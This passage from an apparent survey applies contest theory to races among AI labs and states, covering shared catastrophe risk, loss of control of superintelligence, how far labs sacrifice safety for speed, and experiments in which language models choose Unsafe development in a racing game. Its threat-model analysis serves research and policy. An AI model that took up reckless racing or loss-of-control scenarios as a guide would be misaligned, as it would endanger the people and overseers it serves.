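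Armstrong and his co-authors compared contests between two teams with contests among five and found that too many teams can set off a race to the bottom. They also found that risk falls when capability matters more, because skimping on safety then gives only a small advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) attributes this result to the range of possible capabilities. When the range is wide, a team gives up a smaller part of its score to reach a given level of safety.

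Naudé and Dimitri's own model is closer to Tullock's. Teams choose how much to invest in research, losers pay too, and the prize is fixed. Team i wins with probability

p_i = a_i·x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j)

Here a_i is the upper limit on the team's chance of winning, and b_i measures how hard the research is. There may be no winner. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximises its chance of winning, provided it breaks even on average. If the prize is 100, effort costs 1 per unit, b is 10 for both teams, and a is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, then A spends 70 and wins 70% of the time. B stays out because it would lose money on average whatever amount it spent.

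Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, so the race is unlikely to have many entrants. Their equations also imply, though they don't say so, that the active team spends as much as the prize it can expect to win. This resembles Posner's full dissipation, but here A spends 70 without an active rival because it wants to win and doesn't mind making no profit. If A maximised profit instead, it would spend only about 9. B would then enter and spend about 51, and A would win only 10% of the time.

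### When a catastrophe destroys the prize

Most later models replace spending with shared risk. If AI development goes badly enough, every rival loses the prize and everything else they own. A simple version of this case can be derived from the standard theory, but it is not a published finding.

Suppose n identical firms compete in a raffle and effort costs them no money. Each unit of effort by any firm adds h to the hazard, so if total effort is X, the prize survives with probability e^(−hX). Firm i expects to gain

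V · (x_i / X) · e^(−hX)

More effort raises the firm's chance of winning but lowers the chance that there will be anything to win. For identical firms, the two effects balance when hX = n − 1, which gives

Chance of catastrophe: 1 − e^(−(n−1))

The chance that the prize is destroyed is 63% with two firms and 86% with three. On average, competition destroys 63 or 86 of a prize of 100. In an ordinary raffle, the same firms would spend 50 or 67. A single firm could take the prize with almost no effort or risk. Each of the n firms bears 1/n of the loss, because it expects to hold that share of the prize. As with cuts to review, halving h, the danger of each unit of effort, leads the firms to double their effort, so the total danger stays the same.

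Firms are more careful if they have something else to lose. Suppose each firm also owns a business worth B, which a catastrophe would destroy. The total hazard then falls from n − 1 to (n − 1)π, where π = V/(V + nB) is the prize's share of everything at stake. The table shows the result when the prize and each firm's existing business are both worth 100.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | What each firm expects to have if all race |
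|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 107 |
| 3 | 39% | 81 |
| 4 | 45% | 69 |
| 5 | 49% | 62 |

Each firm has 100 if nobody races. When only two firms race, both gain a little, but with three or more, every firm ends up worse off than if nobody had raced. Even so, no firm wants to drop out alone. If one of three firms did so while the other two carried on as before, it would expect to keep only 72.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a turning point of this kind in a richer model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays arrival. Above a critical market size, the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that they race because a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out, which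 is also the reason in Polborn's model.

When there are more firms, each one also puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes doom more likely once it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but the effect on risk changes direction at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that in markets with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can then invest in both speed and safety.

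Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. The explanation fits the behaviour, but executives could have other reasons to ask for regulation, such as wanting rules that burden smaller competitors more than their own firms.

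*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers an extreme case of this argument, a race between the United States and China in which ruin is equally likely whoever wins. It argues that the option to delay then has no value as a hedge. This holds only if a state's own delay doesn't change the risk. In the raffle above, every unit of effort adds to the risk, so each firm still has some reason to hold back.

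### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models so far, each firm chooses once, so it cannot reward a rival for slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm is and ends when both have stopped. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

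One example is a contest for market share in which a firm's own technology also makes its market more valuable. When the firms are level, a small advance raises a firm's profit at a rate of β + γ/2, where β comes from the more valuable market and γ/2 from customers taken from the rival. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the hazard reaches β + γ/2. If they could agree on a common stopping point, they would stop when the hazard reached β. They would ignore γ/2 because one firm's gain in share is the other's loss.

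In one of the paper's illustrative examples, β is 0.3, γ is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Under the joint agreement, development stops when the hazard reaches 0.3, by which time the chance of a catastrophe is 22%. Under competition, it can continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, and the chance of a catastrophe by then is 78%.

The firms stop only because the hazard eventually exceeds the gain from a lead. If the hazard never exceeds that gain, they race for ever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and catastrophe is certain. Until the rival notices, a firm that stops loses ground and still faces the hazard the rival creates.

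Distrust can have the same effect. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a type that never stops, the firms race to catastrophe in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of it, so firms can avoid all risk by keeping pace with it. Racing is the only equilibrium when its hazard is low, firms keep the safe pace when the hazard is high, and either can happen in between.

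For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when they advance at full speed, and safety research moves at 60% of full speed. Keeping to the safe pace lowers growth by 8 percentage points. The paper's condition then implies that both firms are better off at the safe pace if racing carries an effective hazard above 8% a year. Even then, each may race because it expects the other to.

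Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities, because one can build a lead before its rival reacts. Laboratories often use models internally before releasing them. If outsiders see a model only after six months, a firm that races in secret while its rival keeps the safe pace gains a lead worth 2.4 months of full-speed work. A one-year lag doubles that lead to 4.8 months, which makes racing more tempting.

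More information doesn't help in every model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely. The teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can use the information to work out how much safety to give up but can't respond when a rival holds back.

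### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of competition. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to put into capability research. Each puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that goes faster reaches each level of capability sooner but with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

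If T_i is the month in which lab i arrives, its chance of winning the commercial prize is

p_i = e^(−κT_i) / Σ_j e^(−κT_j)

This is a logit contest, so a lab's chances depend on the differences between arrival dates, not on the ratio of efforts as under Tullock's rule. If every lab arrives a month earlier, nobody's chances change. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's chances, so it corresponds to decisiveness. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% with no head start.

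Call M the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Let d be the monthly discount rate and π again the prize's share of everything at stake. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

M ≥ nd + κ(n−1)π

Gan sets d at 0.25% and π at one half. With a prize of 100, each lab then has other business worth 33, so a lab with a one-in-three chance of the prize has 67 at stake. If it delays by a month, it loses 0.25% of that stake through discounting. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, a loss of 1.7, or 2.5% of the stake. The total loss is 2.75%. But the lab controls only a third of the industry's hazard, so it will wait only if M is at least three times as large, about 8.3%.

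A rule that sets the same research share for every lab delays them all equally. No lab's chance of winning changes, and the whole reduction in hazard counts as a benefit, so the hurdle is just the discount rate, 0.25%.

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
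| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule cuts the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone cuts it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if each lab already counts all the hazard that its own research adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The order in which the two causes are removed matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the hope of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

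None of these figures is an estimate of how real labs behave. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research, then chooses κ to make that share an equilibrium. At that share, M is 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard that labs ignore account for only 0.75%, so the rest has to come from the contest. The 18 months and the 75% risk are also judgements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

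The results are sensitive to that risk. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because labs would want to go faster than that even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5 to 10%. The researchers were not forecasting the risk of a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher, but anyone who put it that low could not use the model to blame the contest. The direction of the main result is more robust, since racing is riskier than the common rule in every case Gan reports.

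### Restraint, safety research and openness in Gan's model

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. If the lab cuts its share to 10% instead, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, while a rule holding every lab to 10% would lower the risk to 52%.

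Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment to go slower will lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to each lab's other business, and by speeding up if it is small. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times one lab's other business. This is Gan's baseline, so a small amount of restraint there has no effect on rivals.

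More safety research also achieves less than it could, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the share spent on capability research rises from 50% to 75%, at the expense of customers. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4% with the same safety share. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge for the same compute, the risk would fall to 63% if labs kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tests with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

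In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of labs. Two labs put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk, while four put in all the compute not reserved for safety and face an 81% risk. Polborn found the opposite, but in that model only the most reckless player determines the risk. In Gan's, all the labs contribute to it, and each additional lab is another rival from whom the others can win the prize.

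Gan finds that complete openness would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would remove the contest. Each lab's research would also affect both arrival and hazard for everyone, so the lab would weigh the two as a common rule does. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Even a short delay gives the publishing lab a head start and brings back part of the contest.

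### Races between states

States have no court or regulator above them to enforce a common rule, so a state will hold back only when that serves its own interest. Roussel and colleagues study when it does, using a model in which two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful mental work. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, which would harm both states equally. The chance of winning follows a logit rule similar to Gan's.

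Suppose two equal states compete for a safe victory worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. When there is little technological uncertainty, racing against a state that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas give the smallest loss from catastrophe at which a state would pause.

| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, nothing for the loser | 159 | 886 |
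| Twice the uncertainty, nothing for the loser | 76 | 216 |
| Low uncertainty, the loser still gets 30 | 81 | 591 |

In the first row, both states race if they rate the harm of a catastrophe below 159, and both pause if they rate it above 886. Between those values, a joint pause and a race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing then improves a state's chances by less, just as a less decisive contest reduces spending.

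Unequal states may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused or both raced. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If the loss from a catastrophe is between 135 and 356, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which brings a stable pause closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. This is weak evidence for their claim, because a government can sign a declaration without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

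Whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models states that gain knowledge over time and decide when to deploy a technology and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. If the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble on a risky version because it has little chance otherwise. Once it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, so the risk falls. If the states are less hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, the race is safer with a clear leader.

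The same model gives a stronger version of Gan's result about safety research. In one example, each state loses 100 in a disaster and 30 if its rival wins the race. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, the states can settle on waiting while one is ahead and using a weaker version once they are level. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that cuts the risk of one deployment from 21% to 16% can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. But beyond a certain point, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

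### Which models have a fixed prize, and which measure dissipation?

| Model | What rivals choose | Prize | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Safety precautions | Fixed, but a disaster can spoil it | None |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Research spending | Fixed | Equals the expected prize |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | AGI, with a risk of doom for all | Resources are scarce; the choice is how to use them |
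| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop | Profits grow with a firm's technology until a catastrophe | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed of development | Profits grow with a firm's capability until a catastrophe | None |
| Gan | Research share of compute | Fixed, but a catastrophe destroys it | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Fixed, with a shared cost if control is lost | None |
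| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy, and which version | Fixed, with a shared cost of disaster | None |

Only Naudé and Dimitri's model has both a fixed prize and spending that rivals choose, so only it yields a dissipation rate directly. The others leave spending out because they are about a different loss. Stafford and colleagues say that in much of the literature on patent races the waste is the losers' research, while in their own model it comes from the shared risk.

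Gan's calibration can be used to estimate how much of the prize's value a race destroys, though this estimate is not one of Gan's results. If the labs race, they face a 75% chance of catastrophe and wait 18 months, so a prize of 100 is worth 24 to them together after discounting. Under the common rule, they face a 6% chance of catastrophe and wait 69 months, and the prize is worth 79. Racing therefore destroys 70% of what the labs could have had, even though they spend nothing in the model. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize is worth 72 when the labs race and 85 under the common rule, so racing destroys only 16%. Any extra spending on chips and power caused by the race would add to these losses.

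## Do people, AI agents and trading firms spend what the theory predicts?

Contest models usually assume that each rival spends the amount that serves it best, given what the others do. People in laboratory contests spend far more than these models predict, while lobbyists appear to spend far less. Studies of AI agents and automated traders show how these competitors race and what they race for, but not how much of the prize's value they spend trying to win it.

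### What people spend in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers can often see who won a contest but not what each rival spent. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, give wars, patent races and lobbying as examples, and add that data on costs and abilities are often proprietary. Economists therefore run contests with volunteers, usually students, so that they can set the prize and the costs and record every choice.

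In a typical experiment, four students each receive 100 points per round and can spend any part of them on tickets, at one point each, for a prize of 100 points. A computer draws the winning ticket, and everyone keeps the points they didn't spend. The students play perhaps 20 or 30 rounds, and the experimenter pays them in cash according to their points. This is the raffle with r = 1. In equilibrium, each student spends 18.75 points per round and the group spends 75.

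Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first Tullock experiment in 1989 to see how the amount of luck in a contest affects effort. Dozens have followed, and most find that people spend more than the equilibrium amount, which economists call overbidding. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed this work in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found a median overbidding rate of 72%. At that rate, each student in the four-person raffle would spend about 32 points, or 129 in total. Each would win 25 on average, and so end the round about 7 points worse off than if they had bought no tickets and kept their 100 points.

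The Innsbruck students who competed in semi-finals and a final overspent by a similar proportion, 69%. The table shows how overbidding by 72% would change total spending in a raffle for a prize of 100.

| Number of rivals | Equilibrium total | Total if everyone spends 72% more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 86 |
| 3 | 67 | 115 |
| 4 | 75 | 129 |
| 10 | 90 | 155 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the overbidding rate depends on the number of rivals. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits earlier analyses of pooled data from 30 Tullock contests, which found that the rate rises with the number of contestants. The table therefore probably overstates spending by pairs and understates it in large groups. Even so, over-dissipation on average seems to be common among students in groups of three or more. The theory rules this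 out for rivals who can walk away and judge their chances correctly.

People's spending also varies more than the theory predicts. Four students with the same endowment and prize should all spend 18.75, but some spend much more than others. Chowdhury and colleagues call this overspreading and report it in every major type of contest.

Overbidding is less consistent in other formats. In all-pay auctions, subjects overspend when three or more compete, but not necessarily when only two do. They also tend to bid either high or low, although in the two-player equilibrium every amount between zero and the prize is equally likely. A 2015 survey by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta found less overbidding in rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and performance depends on both effort and luck.

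### Why people overspend

One popular explanation is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth w to a student on top of the prize money V, the student competes as if the prize were V + w. To raise spending by 72%, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 points when the prize is 100, which seems a lot. This simple version also wrongly predicts that spending rises by the same proportion whatever the number of rivals, and that it rises in two-player all-pay auctions too.

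Joy of winning also can't explain overspending when nobody wins outright. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) cites an experiment in which contestants divided the prize in proportion to their efforts and still made about 30% more effort than in equilibrium. This is well below Sheremeta's median of 72%. The prospect of winning outright could account for the difference, though the experiments behind the median differ in other ways too.

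Some students may instead want to earn more than the others in their group, even if that lowers their own earnings. If everyone in a raffle tries to maximise the gap between their own earnings and the group's average, each spends V/n and total spending equals the prize. That is 100% above equilibrium with two contestants, 33% above it with four and 11% above it with ten. In the experiments, by contrast, the percentage rises with group size. This motive alone also can't push the total past the prize.

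Mistakes fit the pattern better. A student who picks any amount between 0 and 100 at random spends 50 on average. Suppose that 43% of students choose this way and the rest spend the equilibrium amount. Average spending is then 43% too high in a two-player raffle, 72% too high with four players, and almost three times the equilibrium amount with ten. The gap widens because the equilibrium amount per player falls as the group grows, while a random choice still averages 50. In a two-player all-pay auction, the equilibrium average is also 50, so random choices cause no overspending on average. This calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate, and random choice can't fully explain the results, since bids in all-pay auctions cluster at the extremes.

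Luck also makes mistakes hard to notice. Suppose one student spends 40 while the other three spend the equilibrium amount of 18.75 each. The student wins 42% of the time and gains an average of 1.6 points per round, compared with 6.25 if they also spent 18.75. But each round brings either 100 points or nothing, so even after 30 rounds, luck typically shifts the average by about 9 points per round, up or down. The student could easily finish the session believing that heavy spending works.

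If mistakes are the main cause, people should improve with practice. Chowdhury and colleagues report that overbidding typically falls as people repeat a simple contest. It does not fall in some contests with several stages, such as a laboratory tug-of-war. In the pooled data that Chowdhury and Marini revisit, overbidding first rises and then falls as the relative endowment grows. A larger endowment lets people make costlier mistakes, which could explain the rise but not the fall. Subjects who earn their endowment also overbid less than those who are given it.

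None of this shows how a firm would behave. A contractor that lost 7 on every contract worth 100 would eventually run out of money, whereas students get a new endowment each round. A company that can keep raising money from investors may be more like the students. But like the students, firms have trouble learning from their results, because a few large contracts a year give them little evidence of whether a bidding strategy is profitable.

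### Language models in auctions and auction-like games

An AI agent that decides how much to spend might avoid these mistakes or make different ones. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models will play well-known games much as textbooks prescribe because their training data contain the solutions, while people, whose ability to calculate is limited, depart from those solutions systematically. If that holds in the four-person raffle, models would spend about 19 each where students spend about 32, and a market of AI bidders would waste less of the prize than a market of people.

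Nobody had tested this prediction when Teo's paper appeared in May 2026. The paper reviewed 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and found none on Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Results from other games are mixed. When players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, models come closer to equilibrium than people do. But GPT-3.5 was further from equilibrium than people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium in that game is never to cooperate, and GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

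In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play 38 games, including a 15-round all-pay auction with no human players. The paper combines this auction, two others and Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, into one index of competitiveness. All 25 models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on this index.

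Affonso takes this narrow range as evidence that models compete in similarly rational ways. But the models would also score alike if they all spent twice the equilibrium amount in the all-pay auction, so the range does not show that they spend what the theory predicts there. The paper names several games where models come close to the theoretical benchmark, but the all-pay auction isn't one of them. The nine frontier models also faced only scripted opponents, with one trial for each pairing and game.

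The same study found that AI models differ widely in how often they cooperate. This matters in repeated contests, where Firms A and B would both gain from spending less, but only if neither took advantage of the other. Across ten cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last. Whether AI agents limit their spending in a repeated contest may therefore depend on which model each firm uses and whether the agents know when the contest will end. This is an inference, because none of the ten games is a contest in which players choose how much to spend.

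### Language models in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of models and people. It was published in August, after Teo's review. In its game, two companies race to develop AI for a prize of 100. In every round, each company chooses Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in the current round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knows in advance when it will end.

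The company that is further ahead at the end wins the prize, or the two split it if they are level. The winner can then lose everything it has earned, including the prize. The chance of this is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if the company chose Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it chose Unsafe in fewer rounds. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds regardless.

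As in an all-pay auction, a tiny lead decides who wins. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and both companies always choose Safe. Each gets 59. If one company chooses Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, the first company takes the whole prize and its expected payoff rises to 103. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, and each expects the following payoff.

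| Maximum risk | Each company's payoff if both are always Safe | Expected payoff if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

These payoffs follow from the rules and are not results of the experiment. Racing does not reduce the two companies' joint payoff when the risk is low, but it cuts that payoff by more than half at the middle risk level.

Pham and colleagues compared seven language models with about 340 people from an earlier experiment with the same rules. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of the same model did. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average, but its choices depended little on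 its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

For five of the models, the paper also gives the share of Unsafe choices over whole races at each level of risk. The first column of figures shows the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary model | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
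|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 12% |
| 60% | 98% | 71% | 80% | 72% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 2% | 63% | 70% | 54% | 57% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but none came close to the predicted collapse at 90%. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues caution that the evolutionary model describes a population of strategies, so a single AI model that differs from it hasn't necessarily played badly.

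Instructions affected the models' choices more than the rules of the game did. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, barely predicted how they played. A firm that delegates to an AI agent may therefore determine how recklessly it competes by how it words the instructions, perhaps without meaning to.

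The number of companies in the race had no clear effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83% and 87% of the time. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more competition.

Language models may also understand such a game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are far more capable. They describe all their findings as exploratory.

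The experiment measures risky choices, not spending, so it cannot give a dissipation rate. A direct test would give language models the same endowment, prize and instructions that students receive in a four-person raffle, and compare what they spend with 18.75 and 32. This would be simple and cheap, given that Affonso paid about $1,950 for almost 52,000 trials.

### Trading firms that race for speed

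High-frequency trading is a real case of automated competition over speed. The firms' software places and cancels orders within tiny fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Many of their races begin when the price of one asset moves and the price of a related asset on another exchange is briefly out of date. The first firm to trade at the old price makes a profit, and a firm that arrives an instant later gets nothing.

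Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied one such pair in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500 share index, so their prices should move together. When the prices diverged enough to make a profit possible, the opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit per opportunity hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

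Firms had become about 14 times faster at closing the gap, yet the prize was as large as before. As the contest model assumes, effort decided who won but not the size of the prize. The number of opportunities depended on market volatility, which the firms' speed did not control. Budish and his co-authors estimated that the gaps in this one pair of assets were worth about $75 million a year to the firms racing to close them.

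The company Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. A trading firm that used the cable gained an advantage only over firms that didn't, and lost it once its rivals had the same connection or a faster one.

Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they don't show who lost each race to trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's records of every message that traders sent over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders. It found about one race per minute for each of the largest British shares. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of all trading volume.

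The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. But there are so many races that Aquilina and his co-authors estimated the total at roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They estimated that the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or £5 on every £100,000, and calculated that a market design without these races, such as batch auctions, would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

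The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount firms spend to win it. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's theoretical model, firms spend the whole prize on speed, but that result, like Posner's, depends on free entry. In the London data, six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses. If the leading firms are equally fast, the all-pay auction predicts that they still spend the full $5 billion. If one of them can reach any given speed at half the cost of its nearest rival, the predicted spending falls to $2.5 billion. Race data alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

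To calculate the dissipation rate, researchers would need to know how much firms spend on cables, radio links, specialised chips and engineers for these races, separate from the rest of their business. Only that spending counts towards the social loss, because what investors pay to the winners is a transfer. The London records date from 2015 and the American price data end in 2011, so neither shows how newer AI systems have affected speed or spending.

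### Why lobbyists spend so little

In politics, by contrast, firms appear to spend less than the theory predicts. If lobbying worked like the raffle, even two equal rivals would together spend half of what was at stake. But firms often spend very little on lobbying compared with the value of the subsidies, tariffs and licences they stand to gain. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, after Tullock's discussion of it in the 1980s.

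Dickson and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both low spending in politics and overspending in the laboratory. They consider contests in which rivals divide the prize and each additional unit of it is worth less to them than the one before. Let v(z) be the value that a rival puts on a share of size z, and v′(z) the value of a little more. With n equal rivals, r = 1 and a constant cost per unit of effort, they show that

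Dissipation rate: v′(V/n)·(n−1)/n

In the standard model, one more unit of the prize is always worth one unit of outlay, so v′ is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one. If v′ falls as shares grow, the dissipation rate is high for small prizes and low for large ones. For example, suppose two rivals each value their share at the square root of its size.

| Prize (V) | Total outlay | Dissipation rate |
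|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 354% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.35% |

Spending rises much more slowly than the size of the prize, so people spend more than the theory predicts on small laboratory prizes, and lobbyists spend less than it predicts on large political ones.

This explanation fits the laboratory results only under a strong assumption. For two rivals together to spend more than the prize is worth, they must value the first units of the prize over twice as much as the same number of units of outlay. In most experiments, both are points that convert into the same cash, so it is hard to see why people would value a point won that much more than a point saved. The explanation fits politics better, where a group may care a great deal about the first moves toward the policy it wants and less about later ones. It fits A and B's contract less well, because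 a company that wants profit should value the second million about as much as the first.

Low spending also doesn't always mean a small loss. Dickson and colleagues propose measuring dissipation as the share of the value rivals could have enjoyed that they lose by competing. In the square-root example, this share is 25% for every prize in the table, even the largest, where outlay is only 0.35% of the prize. The rivals spend little compared with such a large prize, but the benefit they get from it is also small relative to its size.

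A rival explanation is that many of those who lobby do so on behalf of a group. A tariff on steel helps every domestic steelmaker, including those that contributed nothing to the campaign for it. Suppose two industries of ten equal firms each compete in a raffle for a policy worth 100 to the industry that gets it. Each firm pays for its own lobbying but receives only a tenth of the benefit, so it weighs the cost against 10, not 100. Under the standard theory, the two industries then spend 5 between them instead of 50.

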